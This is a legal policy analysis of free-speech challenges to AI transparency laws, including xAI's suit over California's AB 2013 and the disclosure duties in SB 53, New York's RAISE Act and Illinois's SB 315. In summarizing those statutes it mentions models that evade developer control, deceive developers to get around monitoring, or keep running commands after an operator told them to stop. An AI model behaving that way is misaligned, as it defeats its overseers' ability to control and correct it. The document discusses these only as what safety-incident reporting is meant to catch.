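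xAI compares AB 2013 to the law in *X Corp.* by focusing on two of the twelve topics, how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why the developer cleaned them. The nonprofit answers that there is no controversy about why developers clean data. That is true when they remove duplicates. When a developer filters out posts it considers hateful or false, explaining why could mean taking a position on the same subjects as in *X Corp.* Still, AB 2013 does not name any such category, and a developer can describe its filters in general terms. These two topics are probably the most vulnerable on the list, but they are a small part of it.

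The parties also disagree about what "bias" means. xAI treats the state's concern with bias as an attack on its editorial judgment. The nonprofit describes bias as a technical defect, such as when a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes mispredicts weekend traffic. The labor federation's complaint about "implicit and explicit biases" suggests that some of the bill's supporters were concerned with more than technical defects. But their motives should count for little, because the law does not require anyone to report on bias.

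California's argument that the summaries are useful is strongest for business customers. A hospital or bank could face legal claims if a model it uses contains private or copyrighted material, and it has staff who can read a technical summary. The nonprofit also cites research that found child sexual abuse images in several prominent training datasets. These examples show that the state's interest goes beyond satisfying curiosity, but they do not show that a high-level summary would reveal such material.

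The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, also supports the state. In its brief, described in the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products and finds no sign that AB 2013 unduly burdens xAI's speech. Its support is notable because free-speech groups might be expected to distrust any law that compels speech.

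The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, joined AI researchers in filing a brief arguing that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) suggests that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether developers have done so. AB 2013 might reveal some of this, since it requires developers to say whether and why they cleaned their data, but a developer could answer without mentioning weapons.

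At the hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI, which cites Reuters. The *X Corp.* panel had a similar worry. California could answer that it can demand only facts about how a company makes its product or how the product works. The question is not a reliable sign of how Forrest will vote, since judges often press the side they expect to support. As of November 28, the court had not published a decision.

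### How the climate ruling affects the appeal

The Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the climate-reporting case, nine days before the xAI hearing. The judges in xAI's case have to follow that decision, and most of it favors California.

xAI's narrow definition of commercial speech is hard to reconcile with *Sanchez*. Training data is more closely connected to a sale than the emissions figures that the court treated as commercial speech, because the data shapes the product customers use.

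The court's reasons for rejecting Scope 3 reporting also mostly do not apply to AB 2013. California could itself estimate emissions from a company's suppliers and customers, but it cannot work out what xAI trained Grok on. The law does not require the forecasts or policy opinions that counted against the climate-risk reports.

xAI could reply that the owners of datasets, and the copyright in them, are facts about third parties, like a supplier's emissions. This has some force for huge collections of web pages, where a developer may not know who owns what. But the developer chose the data and used it to make its product, and the law only requires it to say whether any of the material is protected, not to trace every owner.

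*Sanchez* helps California less on the question Bernal left open, because Bernal had much less evidence about whether training-data summaries help anyone than the climate panel had about emissions reports. AB 2013 could still fail a test that the emissions law passed.

### What each outcome would mean for safety disclosures

The Ninth Circuit will most likely affirm under intermediate scrutiny, the test it used for the Oregon law and the Scope 1 and 2 requirements. California could then keep its disclosure laws but would need evidence to defend each one. Transformer reports a concern that even this test would encourage companies to sue.

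Such a ruling would not automatically cover safety disclosures. Bernal called the summaries commercial speech because they help customers compare models. But people harmed by a cyberattack or an engineered virus may never have used the model that helped cause it. A state would have to persuade judges that customers also care about such risks when choosing a model, or that information about a product's dangers to others is commercial speech too. It would then have to show that publication serves public safety.

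An affirmance under *Zauderer* would help states more. A law that required plain facts about a model, such as which safety tests the developer ran, would need little supporting evidence. The Ninth Circuit would also have applied that lenient test to a document on a company's website, which the D.C. Circuit refused to do in 2015. But the court would not have to decide whether a safety framework or a prediction of catastrophic risk is "purely factual and uncontroversial", because AB 2013 requires neither.

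The worst result for states would be a ruling that the summaries are not commercial speech. If summaries that resemble a product's ingredient list fall outside that category, a document about catastrophic risk almost certainly does too, and strict scrutiny would apply to both. Transformer reports that legal experts fear for the transparency rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Its headline overstates the threat, because the Ninth Circuit's decision would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. Such a ruling is also unlikely after *Sanchez*. Even in July, a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined the nonprofit's brief for the state, called xAI's chances "probably pretty low".

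The Supreme Court is a more plausible source of such a ruling. If it takes the Oregon case and narrows the definition of commercial speech, a victory for California in the Ninth Circuit might not last. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that California could still rely on *CTIA* and other decisions that predate the Oregon ruling. That would work only if the justices confined themselves to the Oregon panel's reasoning, because a new definition of commercial speech would override the older Ninth Circuit cases too.

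xAI could also win on narrower grounds. The Ninth Circuit might treat the summaries as commercial speech but find that California has not justified them, in which case other states could try to defend their own laws with better evidence. A win on trade secrets would probably threaten safety laws less, since SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

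## What must frontier developers disclose under current law?

Three states have passed disclosure laws specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws list topics for each developer to address in its own words, whereas the SEC's conflict-minerals rule prescribed a sentence for companies to repeat.

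### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. Most of the bill's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

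Nearly all of those duties concern "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

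- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm caused by other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The thresholds are high enough that a cyberattack carried out by a model acting alone that cost hospitals $200 million would not count as a catastrophe unless it also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

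### What developers must publish in California

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, post it on its website and follow it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting and assessing the thresholds that show whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying safeguards in light of those assessments;
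- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out the framework;
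- managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The statute does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. Each developer decides these in its own framework and can then face a penalty for breaking it. This gives companies a reason to write vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change.

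SB 53 also requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A model used only in-house does not need a report.

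Large developers must add summaries of the assessments of catastrophic risk from the model that they carried out under their own frameworks, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the frameworks. The law does not list tests that a developer must run. A model card that contains the required information is enough.

The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report consistently or in enough detail.

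### What developers must report to the state

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The statute defines four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
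- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The state's reporting form must cover the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

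The injury requirement excludes some serious events. If a foreign spy agency copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless a catastrophe followed. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers amended the bill to narrow several categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The category for deceptive models still requires no injury, but someone has to judge whether the behavior shows a greater catastrophic risk.

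Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing.

The public cannot obtain the incident reports or the internal-use summaries through California's public records law. The state may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

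### Redactions, false statements and penalties

A developer may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. The bans apply to voluntary statements as well as those in required reports, but unlike the other duties, they do not require a company to say anything.

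Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that fails to publish a transparency report has broken the law but does not face this penalty.

The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to tell employees who handle critical safety risks about their rights. A severability clause preserves the rest of the act if a court strikes down one part, and the RAISE Act has a similar clause. So a successful challenge to the risk summary requirement, for example, would be unlikely to invalidate the incident reporting requirement.

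### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one that closely follows SB 53, using the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), confirms the start date of January 1, 2027.

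The main differences from California are these:

- **Detail.** The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the ten topics. California's text does not include those words.
- **Incident reports.** Developers have 72 hours instead of 15 days. The clock starts when they determine that an incident has happened, or when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has.
- **Ownership.** A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of its names, addresses, contacts and owners. A private company must list everyone who holds at least 5 percent of it, or did so in the past five years. A public company lists only those who hold at least 50 percent. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed.
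- **New rules.** A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which receives the reports, may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency.
- **Penalties.** The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, plus $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file its ownership statement or correct false information in it.

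New York's list of disclosures is the least settled of the three because the office could use its rulemaking power to add a duty that the legislature never debated. A developer might accept the statute but challenge the new rule.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Most provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but under the Act the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin in 2028. The transparency report has no later date, so in 2027 Illinois will require large developers to summarize assessments made under frameworks that it does not yet require. This should cause little trouble in practice because the same companies already need frameworks in California.

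Illinois, like New York, sets a 72-hour deadline, requires an ownership statement and has maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million. Incident reports go to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Large developers must provide their risk summaries in machine-readable format.

The larger addition is a yearly independent audit, which Dougherty (2026) reports is the first such requirement in the nation. A large developer must hire an auditor with no financial ties to it and give the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency requirements, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a redacted copy and a summary of the findings on its website. The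 developer could therefore have to publish criticism of itself that it disagrees with and that neither it nor the state wrote.

Few large developers could avoid these rules by staying out of the three states. Lawmakers estimate that the states account for about 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty.

### Proposals in Congress

Industry groups have asked for one federal transparency standard in place of several state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. The bill that article discusses, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, would not provide one because it contains no clause overriding state laws. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced it on March 26, 2026.

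The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write disclosure rules within a year. Besides companies whose models pass the 10²⁶ threshold, the rules would cover those whose models have more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or perform well at tasks that pose significant risks. Fully open-source models would be exempt. Companies would have to disclose:

- where their training data came from, its approximate size and its composition;
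- each model's intended purposes and its foreseen limitations or risks;
- how they monitor and respond to harmful incidents;
- how they align the model with a federal risk framework, a similar technical standard or a published specification of how it should behave;
- how the model performs on standard tests, and its precautions on riskier subjects;
- how much computing power they used to train and operate it.

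Under the bill, the FTC would decide which items companies must publish and which they need only submit to the agency. The subjects for testing include biological weapons and cybersecurity, but also elections, law enforcement and hiring, which bring the bill closer than the state laws to the politically divisive subjects in *X Corp.*, the social media case. The bill does not list trade secrets as a permitted ground for redaction.

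The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much closer to SB 53. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives with four others in July. The bill would require a public safety framework and a yearly compliance audit from frontier developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Those thresholds would cover a heavily funded company with few sales, which might escape the full state requirements. The bill would also count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

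LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the federal bill as pending in committee. Under the bill, licensed outside organizations would assess whether safeguards were adequate at developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The standard would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a much more open-ended judgment than the state laws require. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, reports that the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

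Other proposals would also override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals.

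A federal law would still raise the free-speech question, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. It might even help developers who object to disclosure if their challenge reached the D.C. Circuit, where the 2015 ruling still limits *Zauderer* review.

### The executive order and possible challenges

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered excessive. Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) explains that only Congress, not the president, can preempt state laws. The order therefore works indirectly, and AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarizes its main tools: a task force to challenge state laws in court, an official evaluation of those laws, and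 limits on federal funding, including broadband grants, for states that do not comply with a national framework.

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), also raises the compelled-speech objection. It directs the Secretary of Commerce to identify state laws that may require AI developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment, but does not specify which disclosures would violate it. It also asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws, so the administration evidently does not object to all compelled disclosure.

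The White House later asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which its legislative framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would still let states enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

No court appears to have ruled on a free-speech challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. xAI's lawsuit concerns only AB 2013, but the legal experts cited by Transformer fear that it could endanger the other three laws. Large developers may see little reason to sue over frameworks they were already publishing. New York's and Illinois's laws could still be challenged around when they take effect, as AB 2013 was.

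### An inventory of the state disclosures

The constitutional arguments depend partly on the kind of statement a law requires. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. The developer could report a past fact (the model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly), an inference from the evidence (this score amounts to expert-level help), a forecast (the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths), or a current policy (its rule for deciding whether to release such a model). A summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment may contain all four, and the statutes do not specify how much of each it must include.

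The table covers the three state laws. "Past fact" includes present facts that a company can look up, such as the languages a model supports.

| Item disclosed | Required by | Audience | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, output types, website and contact route | All three | Public | Past fact |
| Intended uses and restrictions on use | All three | Public | Current policy |
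| Safety framework | All three (Illinois from 2028) | Public | Current policy |
| Justification for a material change to the framework | All three (Illinois from 2028) | Public | Current policy, often with inference |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | All three | Public | Past fact, inference and forecast |
| Role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | All three | Public | Past fact |
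| Description of redactions and the reasons for them | All three | Public | Past fact and inference |
| Summaries of assessments of risk from internal use | All three | Government | Past fact, inference and forecast |
| Critical safety incident report | All three | Government | Past fact, with inference about whether the event qualifies |
| 24-hour report of imminent danger | All three | Government | Past fact and forecast |
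| Ownership, addresses and contacts | New York and Illinois | Government; public list of filers | Past fact |
| Independent audit report and summary | Illinois, from 2028 | Public and government | Past fact and the auditor's inference |

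## Which safety disclosures fall clearly on one side or the other?

A state can most safely require a developer to disclose specific facts about its own model, such as the model's release date or its score on a named test. The state is most likely to lose in court when it makes a developer deliver a verdict, accept blame or repeat a warning the state wrote. Courts do not appear to have ruled on these AI disclosures, except for the training-data summaries, so this sorting depends on how judges have treated other products and reports.

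### Why even plain facts usually face intermediate scrutiny

Under *Zauderer*, courts are supposed to review compelled "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements leniently. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit majority held that *Zauderer* does not cover a web report that is neither an advertisement nor a product label, however factual it is. A developer would normally publish its safety facts in such a report, so under that ruling a state requirement to disclose even a release date there would have to pass at least intermediate scrutiny.

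Some courts apply *Zauderer* beyond advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have applied it to a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made companies explain why they buy back their own shares. The Ninth Circuit's recent cases on drug prices and emissions, however, relied on intermediate scrutiny, as Judge Bernal did for training data. A legislature that wants its law to survive in every circuit should prepare to meet intermediate scrutiny and not rely on *Zauderer*.

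A disclosure is therefore "likely to survive" only if the state has a good reason for requiring it and some evidence that it helps. The report must also count as commercial speech, which a developer would probably dispute first. The Chamber of Commerce disputed this for California's climate reports, arguing that they were not "closely tethered" to a product, according to Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*. If a court accepted that argument for AI reports, strict scrutiny would apply, and even requiring developers to disclose a release date would be hard to defend.

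The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument as applied to a company's own emissions, and it is weaker still for a transparency report, which describes one model that customers can use. In a tobacco case before the 2015 ruling, the D.C. Circuit had defined commercial speech to include "material representations about the efficacy, safety, and quality" of a product. A state defending a requirement to publish test scores would quote that definition. The developer would point out that the definition also mentions information meant to persuade people to buy, and nobody publishes a model's score on a bioweapons test for that reason. Judge Srinivasan thought in 2015 that the definition also covered information that discourages a purchase, which must be right if product warnings are to count as commercial speech.

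### Facts that a state can probably require

A model's release date and intended uses are the legally safest items to require, and the three state laws on frontier developers already require them. They resemble the date and directions on a package. Readers need the release date to know which version a safety report describes and whether the report came out on time, which answers a developer's possible objection that the date does nothing for public safety. Stating intended uses involves more choice, since people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. But the developer still describes its own product in its own words, and the state does not tell it which uses are good.

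**Training compute.** The amount of computation used to train a model is a fact about the developer's own operations, like its fuel use. The developer has the records, and the state could only estimate the figure from outside. The best objection to requiring disclosure is that customers have little use for the figure. A hospital choosing a model wants to know how well it answers medical questions. A state would do better to argue that compute shows which models are large enough to fall under its safety law, although a regulator could learn this without making the number public. Rivals might also learn something from an exact figure, so a range would be easier to defend.

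Another tester can check a score on a named test if the developer states the method, for example that a model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly with web search and one attempt at each. The score also describes how the product performs, which xAI told the court matters more to customers than training data. A developer would object that the number means little to most readers and may alarm them. That objection has some force when experts disagree about the test.

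A law might require a developer to disclose incidents that have already occurred, such as an intruder copying a model's weights on a certain day, or a model running commands for 40 minutes after an operator told it to stop. These are past events in the developer's own systems. The developer could compare this duty to the conflict-minerals phrase, because it would have to publicize its own failure. The 2015 majority agreed with the manufacturers that making a company "publicly condemn itself" may shape its behavior more effectively than a government announcement, but that this makes the requirement more offensive to the Constitution.

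An incident report doesn't have to condemn the company. Srinivasan distinguished facts about a product from Hawthorne's scarlet letter, which exposed something personal that its wearer had a strong interest in keeping private. A company has no comparable interest in hiding a security failure in a product it sells. The more serious difficulty is that somebody must decide what counts as an incident. Deciding whether a model ignored a stop command takes much less judgment than deciding whether the developer lost control of it, and a statute can require reports of events like the first.

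A developer can disclose **whether outsiders tested the model** with a yes or no, plus the tester's name and the dates. A "no" may sound like a reproach, even though the developer may have had good reasons to test in-house. This disclosure resembles the notice for unlicensed centers in *NIFLA*, the pregnancy-clinic case. That notice failed partly because it had to be so large and prominent. A line in a model's report is a far lighter burden, and the developer can add its reasons there.

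**The text of policies already in force.** This is the least secure of the six. A safety policy tells customers how the company runs its service, and publishing it word for word adds no new statement. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the social media case, the Ninth Circuit left open whether a state can require companies to disclose existing policies. Opinions in a policy also still count as opinions, so a rule for suspending accounts is safer to require than a passage on why the company thinks advanced AI is worth the risk. A law that makes developers write a policy they do not have raises further problems, as the required safety frameworks do.

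### Statements that would probably fail

Suppose a state required developers to describe certain models as "not found to be catastrophe-safe". That phrase closely resembles the one the D.C. Circuit struck down. The state would argue, as the SEC did, that a term defined by statute is factual.

Srinivasan accepted that argument for "DRC conflict free", but probably would not have accepted it for "catastrophe-safe". That label is much more like "environmentally unsustainable", which he thought readers would take as an opinion however a statute defined it. Most people think they know what "safe" means and would not look up the statutory definition.

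A law that makes a developer admit moral responsibility, for example by stating that it "shares responsibility for harm done with its models", is even harder to defend. It would require the confession of blame that the D.C. Circuit condemned in the conflict-minerals phrase and that the Ninth Circuit did not find in the emissions figures. The nearest thing to a counterexample is the tobacco case, in which a company had to publish corrective statements. Those statements corrected what the company had told the public about its products, so they do not show that a legislature can make a whole industry accept blame in advance.

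A scripted warning that AI could cause human extinction is legally vulnerable because specialists disagree about the forecast and because it bears on the political question of whether governments should slow AI development. California could not make sellers carry even a balanced warning about glyphosate, although regulators debating its risks had decades of studies to draw on. The Fifth Circuit upheld far more graphic cigarette warnings, which a state would cite, but nobody seriously disputes that smoking causes cancer. The state can also publish an extinction warning itself instead of requiring developers to do so.

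Laws that require a developer to state its position on political bias or misinformation would probably fail for the reasons given in *X Corp.* Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly warn that assessments of possible bias are harder to defend than facts about training data. Requiring a score on a political-bias test instead would help less than requiring one on a chemistry test, because whoever writes a bias test has to decide which answers are neutral. If the state picks the test, the developer must measure its model against the state's idea of neutrality. A requirement to publish the result of a bias test that the developer chose and ran for its own purposes would be easier to defend.

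Finally, a state might want figures on what unrelated people do with a model, such as how many fraudulent emails they write with copies they have downloaded. This resembles the Scope 3 requirement in California's climate law, which covered emissions by suppliers and customers. The developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers, so it would have to guess, and the state can guess too. The state's best argument is that harm from a model usually happens in other people's hands, so these are the numbers the public most needs. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the state could ask instead how many accounts the developer closed for seeking help with weapons. That figure describes the developer's own conduct. (The counts of removed posts in *X Corp.* also described a company's conduct, but they depended on categories such as hate speech, whose meaning is much more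 politically contested.)

### Is a test score "controversial" if researchers dispute what it measures?

A law might require developers to publish their models' scores on a particular virology test. Some researchers might believe that a score of 70 out of 100 shows a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Others might reply that answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory, and that the score is weak evidence of real danger.

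The score is "uncontroversial" on Srinivasan's reading of the term, because both camps agree that the model got 70 questions right. The phone-radiation case supports this conclusion, since Berkeley's notice survived the free-speech challenge even though scientists dispute the danger.

The acrylamide and glyphosate cases show how the state could still lose. In both, the Ninth Circuit looked at what a shopper would conclude from the warning. A court would likely examine a score published under the heading "Bioweapon capability: 70%" the same way. Some readers would think the model can do 70 percent of the work of making a weapon, or that there is a 70 percent chance of an attack. The 2015 majority observed in a footnote that strictly true statements can mislead, as Zauderer's own advertisement had.

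The state can avoid most of this with plain, factual wording, such as "The model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly on the named test," which makes no claim about weapons. The law should also let the developer explain what it thinks the test fails to measure. The Supreme Court has treated the freedom to add information as a reason for lenient review, although the D.C. Circuit did not think an explanation cured the problem with the conflict-minerals phrase. An explanation should help more here, because the developer would be interpreting a number rather than trying to take back an accusation.

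Scientific opinion about the test may also change. The 2015 majority raised this problem with its example of cholesterol in eggs, but AI tests can become outdated much faster than dietary advice, because models improve and old questions become easy. A statute that permanently names one test may eventually require a number that no expert finds informative. It would be better to let an agency update the required tests, or to require results from whatever tests the developer ran.

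A dispute about what a score means probably does not make the score itself "controversial", provided the law requires developers to disclose only the number and the method. But if a court applies intermediate scrutiny, the developer can use the same criticisms to argue that the test measures nothing useful, so publishing the score does not advance public safety even if everyone agrees on the result.

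### Do developers' own warnings make a scripted one less objectionable?

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that AI executives increasingly say their technology could one day threaten humanity's existence. A state might argue that a developer has little basis for objecting to printing a warning that its own chief executive gives in interviews. This argument would answer part of the reasoning of the D.C. Circuit, which imagined a company that sincerely rejected the government's message.

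A speaker who has said something once keeps the right to decide when to say it again and in which words. An executive may say that extinction is possible but unlikely, that careful companies can prevent it, and that other companies are the greater danger. A mandatory one-sentence warning on a product page would omit these qualifications. The law would also cover every frontier developer, including any whose leaders think the warning is nonsense.

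The state could try to limit the duty to developers whose executives have warned of catastrophe. That would make matters worse, because the law would burden companies for having expressed an opinion. Executives who wanted to avoid the label would stop discussing the risk publicly, and people would learn less about it.

A better argument for the state is that some developers mislead customers by warning of disaster in one place and advertising safe products in another. California made a similar argument about green branding in the climate case, but the evidence did not support it, as Morrison Foerster explains. Developers' warnings about extinction are no better as evidence of deception. If a developer did falsely advertise a model as harmless, the natural remedy would be a correction about that model, not a statement about the risk of human extinction.

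Developers also have a practical reason to resist putting warnings on their product pages: lawyers suing them would want to quote those warnings, even if the state had written them. Four nonprofits filed one such lawsuit on November 12, 2026, to stop five companies from developing advanced AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

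The executives' statements strengthen a state's case for requiring test results and incident reports. A developer whose leaders call the danger serious will struggle to persuade a judge that the state has no substantial interest in public safety, or that the legislature invented the problem. Even with those statements, a law requiring a scripted warning would probably fail in court.

### Drafting for facts without avoiding alarming ones

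Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote their advice to legislators in June 2026 for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. They suggest starting with the problem the law is meant to solve and the information needed to solve it. They then offer three principles:

- ask for facts rather than judgments;
- connect the disclosure to an AI product or service, and to how the company develops or uses it, especially where this helps people evaluate a model;
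- do not make companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue, or make judgments based on that framing.

They add that when a badly drafted law loses in court, the precedent may also endanger better laws. For example, companies now cite *NIFLA*, a case about abortion, to challenge warnings about chemicals.

The advice fits the later climate ruling well. The second principle, connecting the disclosure to a product or service, is harder to follow for safety than for training data. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack matters mainly to the victims, who may never have been customers. A legislature can partly satisfy the principle by tying each disclosure to a named model and explaining why business customers would want the information. A bank, for example, may care whether the model it gives its staff has resisted outsiders' attempts to misuse it.

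It would be a mistake for legislators to require only bland information, even though judges may be warier of disclosures implying that a product is harmful. Srinivasan argued in 2015 that alarming facts are still facts. He cited the duties to disclose calorie counts and mercury content, which manufacturers would rather avoid. Disclosures are often required because customers may react to them.

The majority objected to the accusation it heard in the phrase "conflict free", but it did not deny that a fact can be unwelcome. A law can therefore require a developer to disclose a very bad test result, as long as it does not also require words such as "unsafe" or "reckless". The result may alarm readers, but the developer does not have to judge it for them.

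### Turning a label into a factual duty

The "catastrophe-safe" label can illustrate how much information survives a redraft. Suppose the statute calls a model "catastrophe-safe" if an outside evaluator has given it two named tests, one on virology and one on hacking, and it answered fewer than 20 of 100 questions correctly on each. The developer of any other model must state on its website that the model has "not been found to be catastrophe-safe". A legislature could rewrite the duty in six steps:

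1. **Find the facts behind the label.** They are whether an outside evaluator gave the model each test, and how many questions it answered correctly.
2. **Delete the coined term.** The developer could quote the definition instead, as Srinivasan presumed the manufacturers would have been willing to do in 2015. It would state that no outside evaluator has found the model to score below 20 on both tests.
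3. **Separate the cases that the label combines.** A model that scored 95 and a model that nobody tested would still carry the same sentence. The law should make the developer report on each test separately and say if no outside evaluator ran it.
4. **Replace the threshold with the score.** The number 20 is the state's view of how much capability is too much. The developer can report 34 without endorsing that view.
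5. **Ask for the method and allow comments.** The report should give the version tested, the number of attempts and any tools the model could use. The developer may add what it thinks the result means.
6. **Leave the verdict to the state.** A state agency can publish the threshold on its own website, with a list of the models that exceed it.

The developer's statement might now read: "In March 2027, an outside evaluator gave this version the virology test. The model answered 34 of 100 questions correctly, with web search and one attempt per question. No outside evaluator has given it the hacking test." The developer would also name the evaluator.

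A government needs the underlying facts before it can publish a verdict. In the conflict-minerals case, the court thought the government could have compiled its own list of products. But Congress had already told the Commerce Department to list the world's conflict-mineral processing facilities, and the department could only list every facility it knew of that processed the four minerals. It admitted in 2014 that it could not tell which ones financed armed groups. Under the redraft, developers supply the facts and the state publishes its own verdict.

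Without the label, readers lose a quick signal on the developer's page, and some will never visit the agency's site. But a uniform table of scores would make models as easy to compare as a uniform label does, and it would also distinguish a model just over the threshold from one far above it, which the label does not.

A developer could still object that the state, by choosing the tests, implies that they matter. That is a mild form of framing, and California's emissions law also decided what companies had to measure. A more practical weakness of the redraft is that a developer that expects a bad score might avoid outside evaluators, since "no outside evaluator has given it the test" looks better than 95 out of 100. The state could respond by requiring the tests. Running a test is conduct, so a free-speech challenge would have to focus on the duty to publish the result.

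## Are required risk assessments and safety frameworks fact or opinion?

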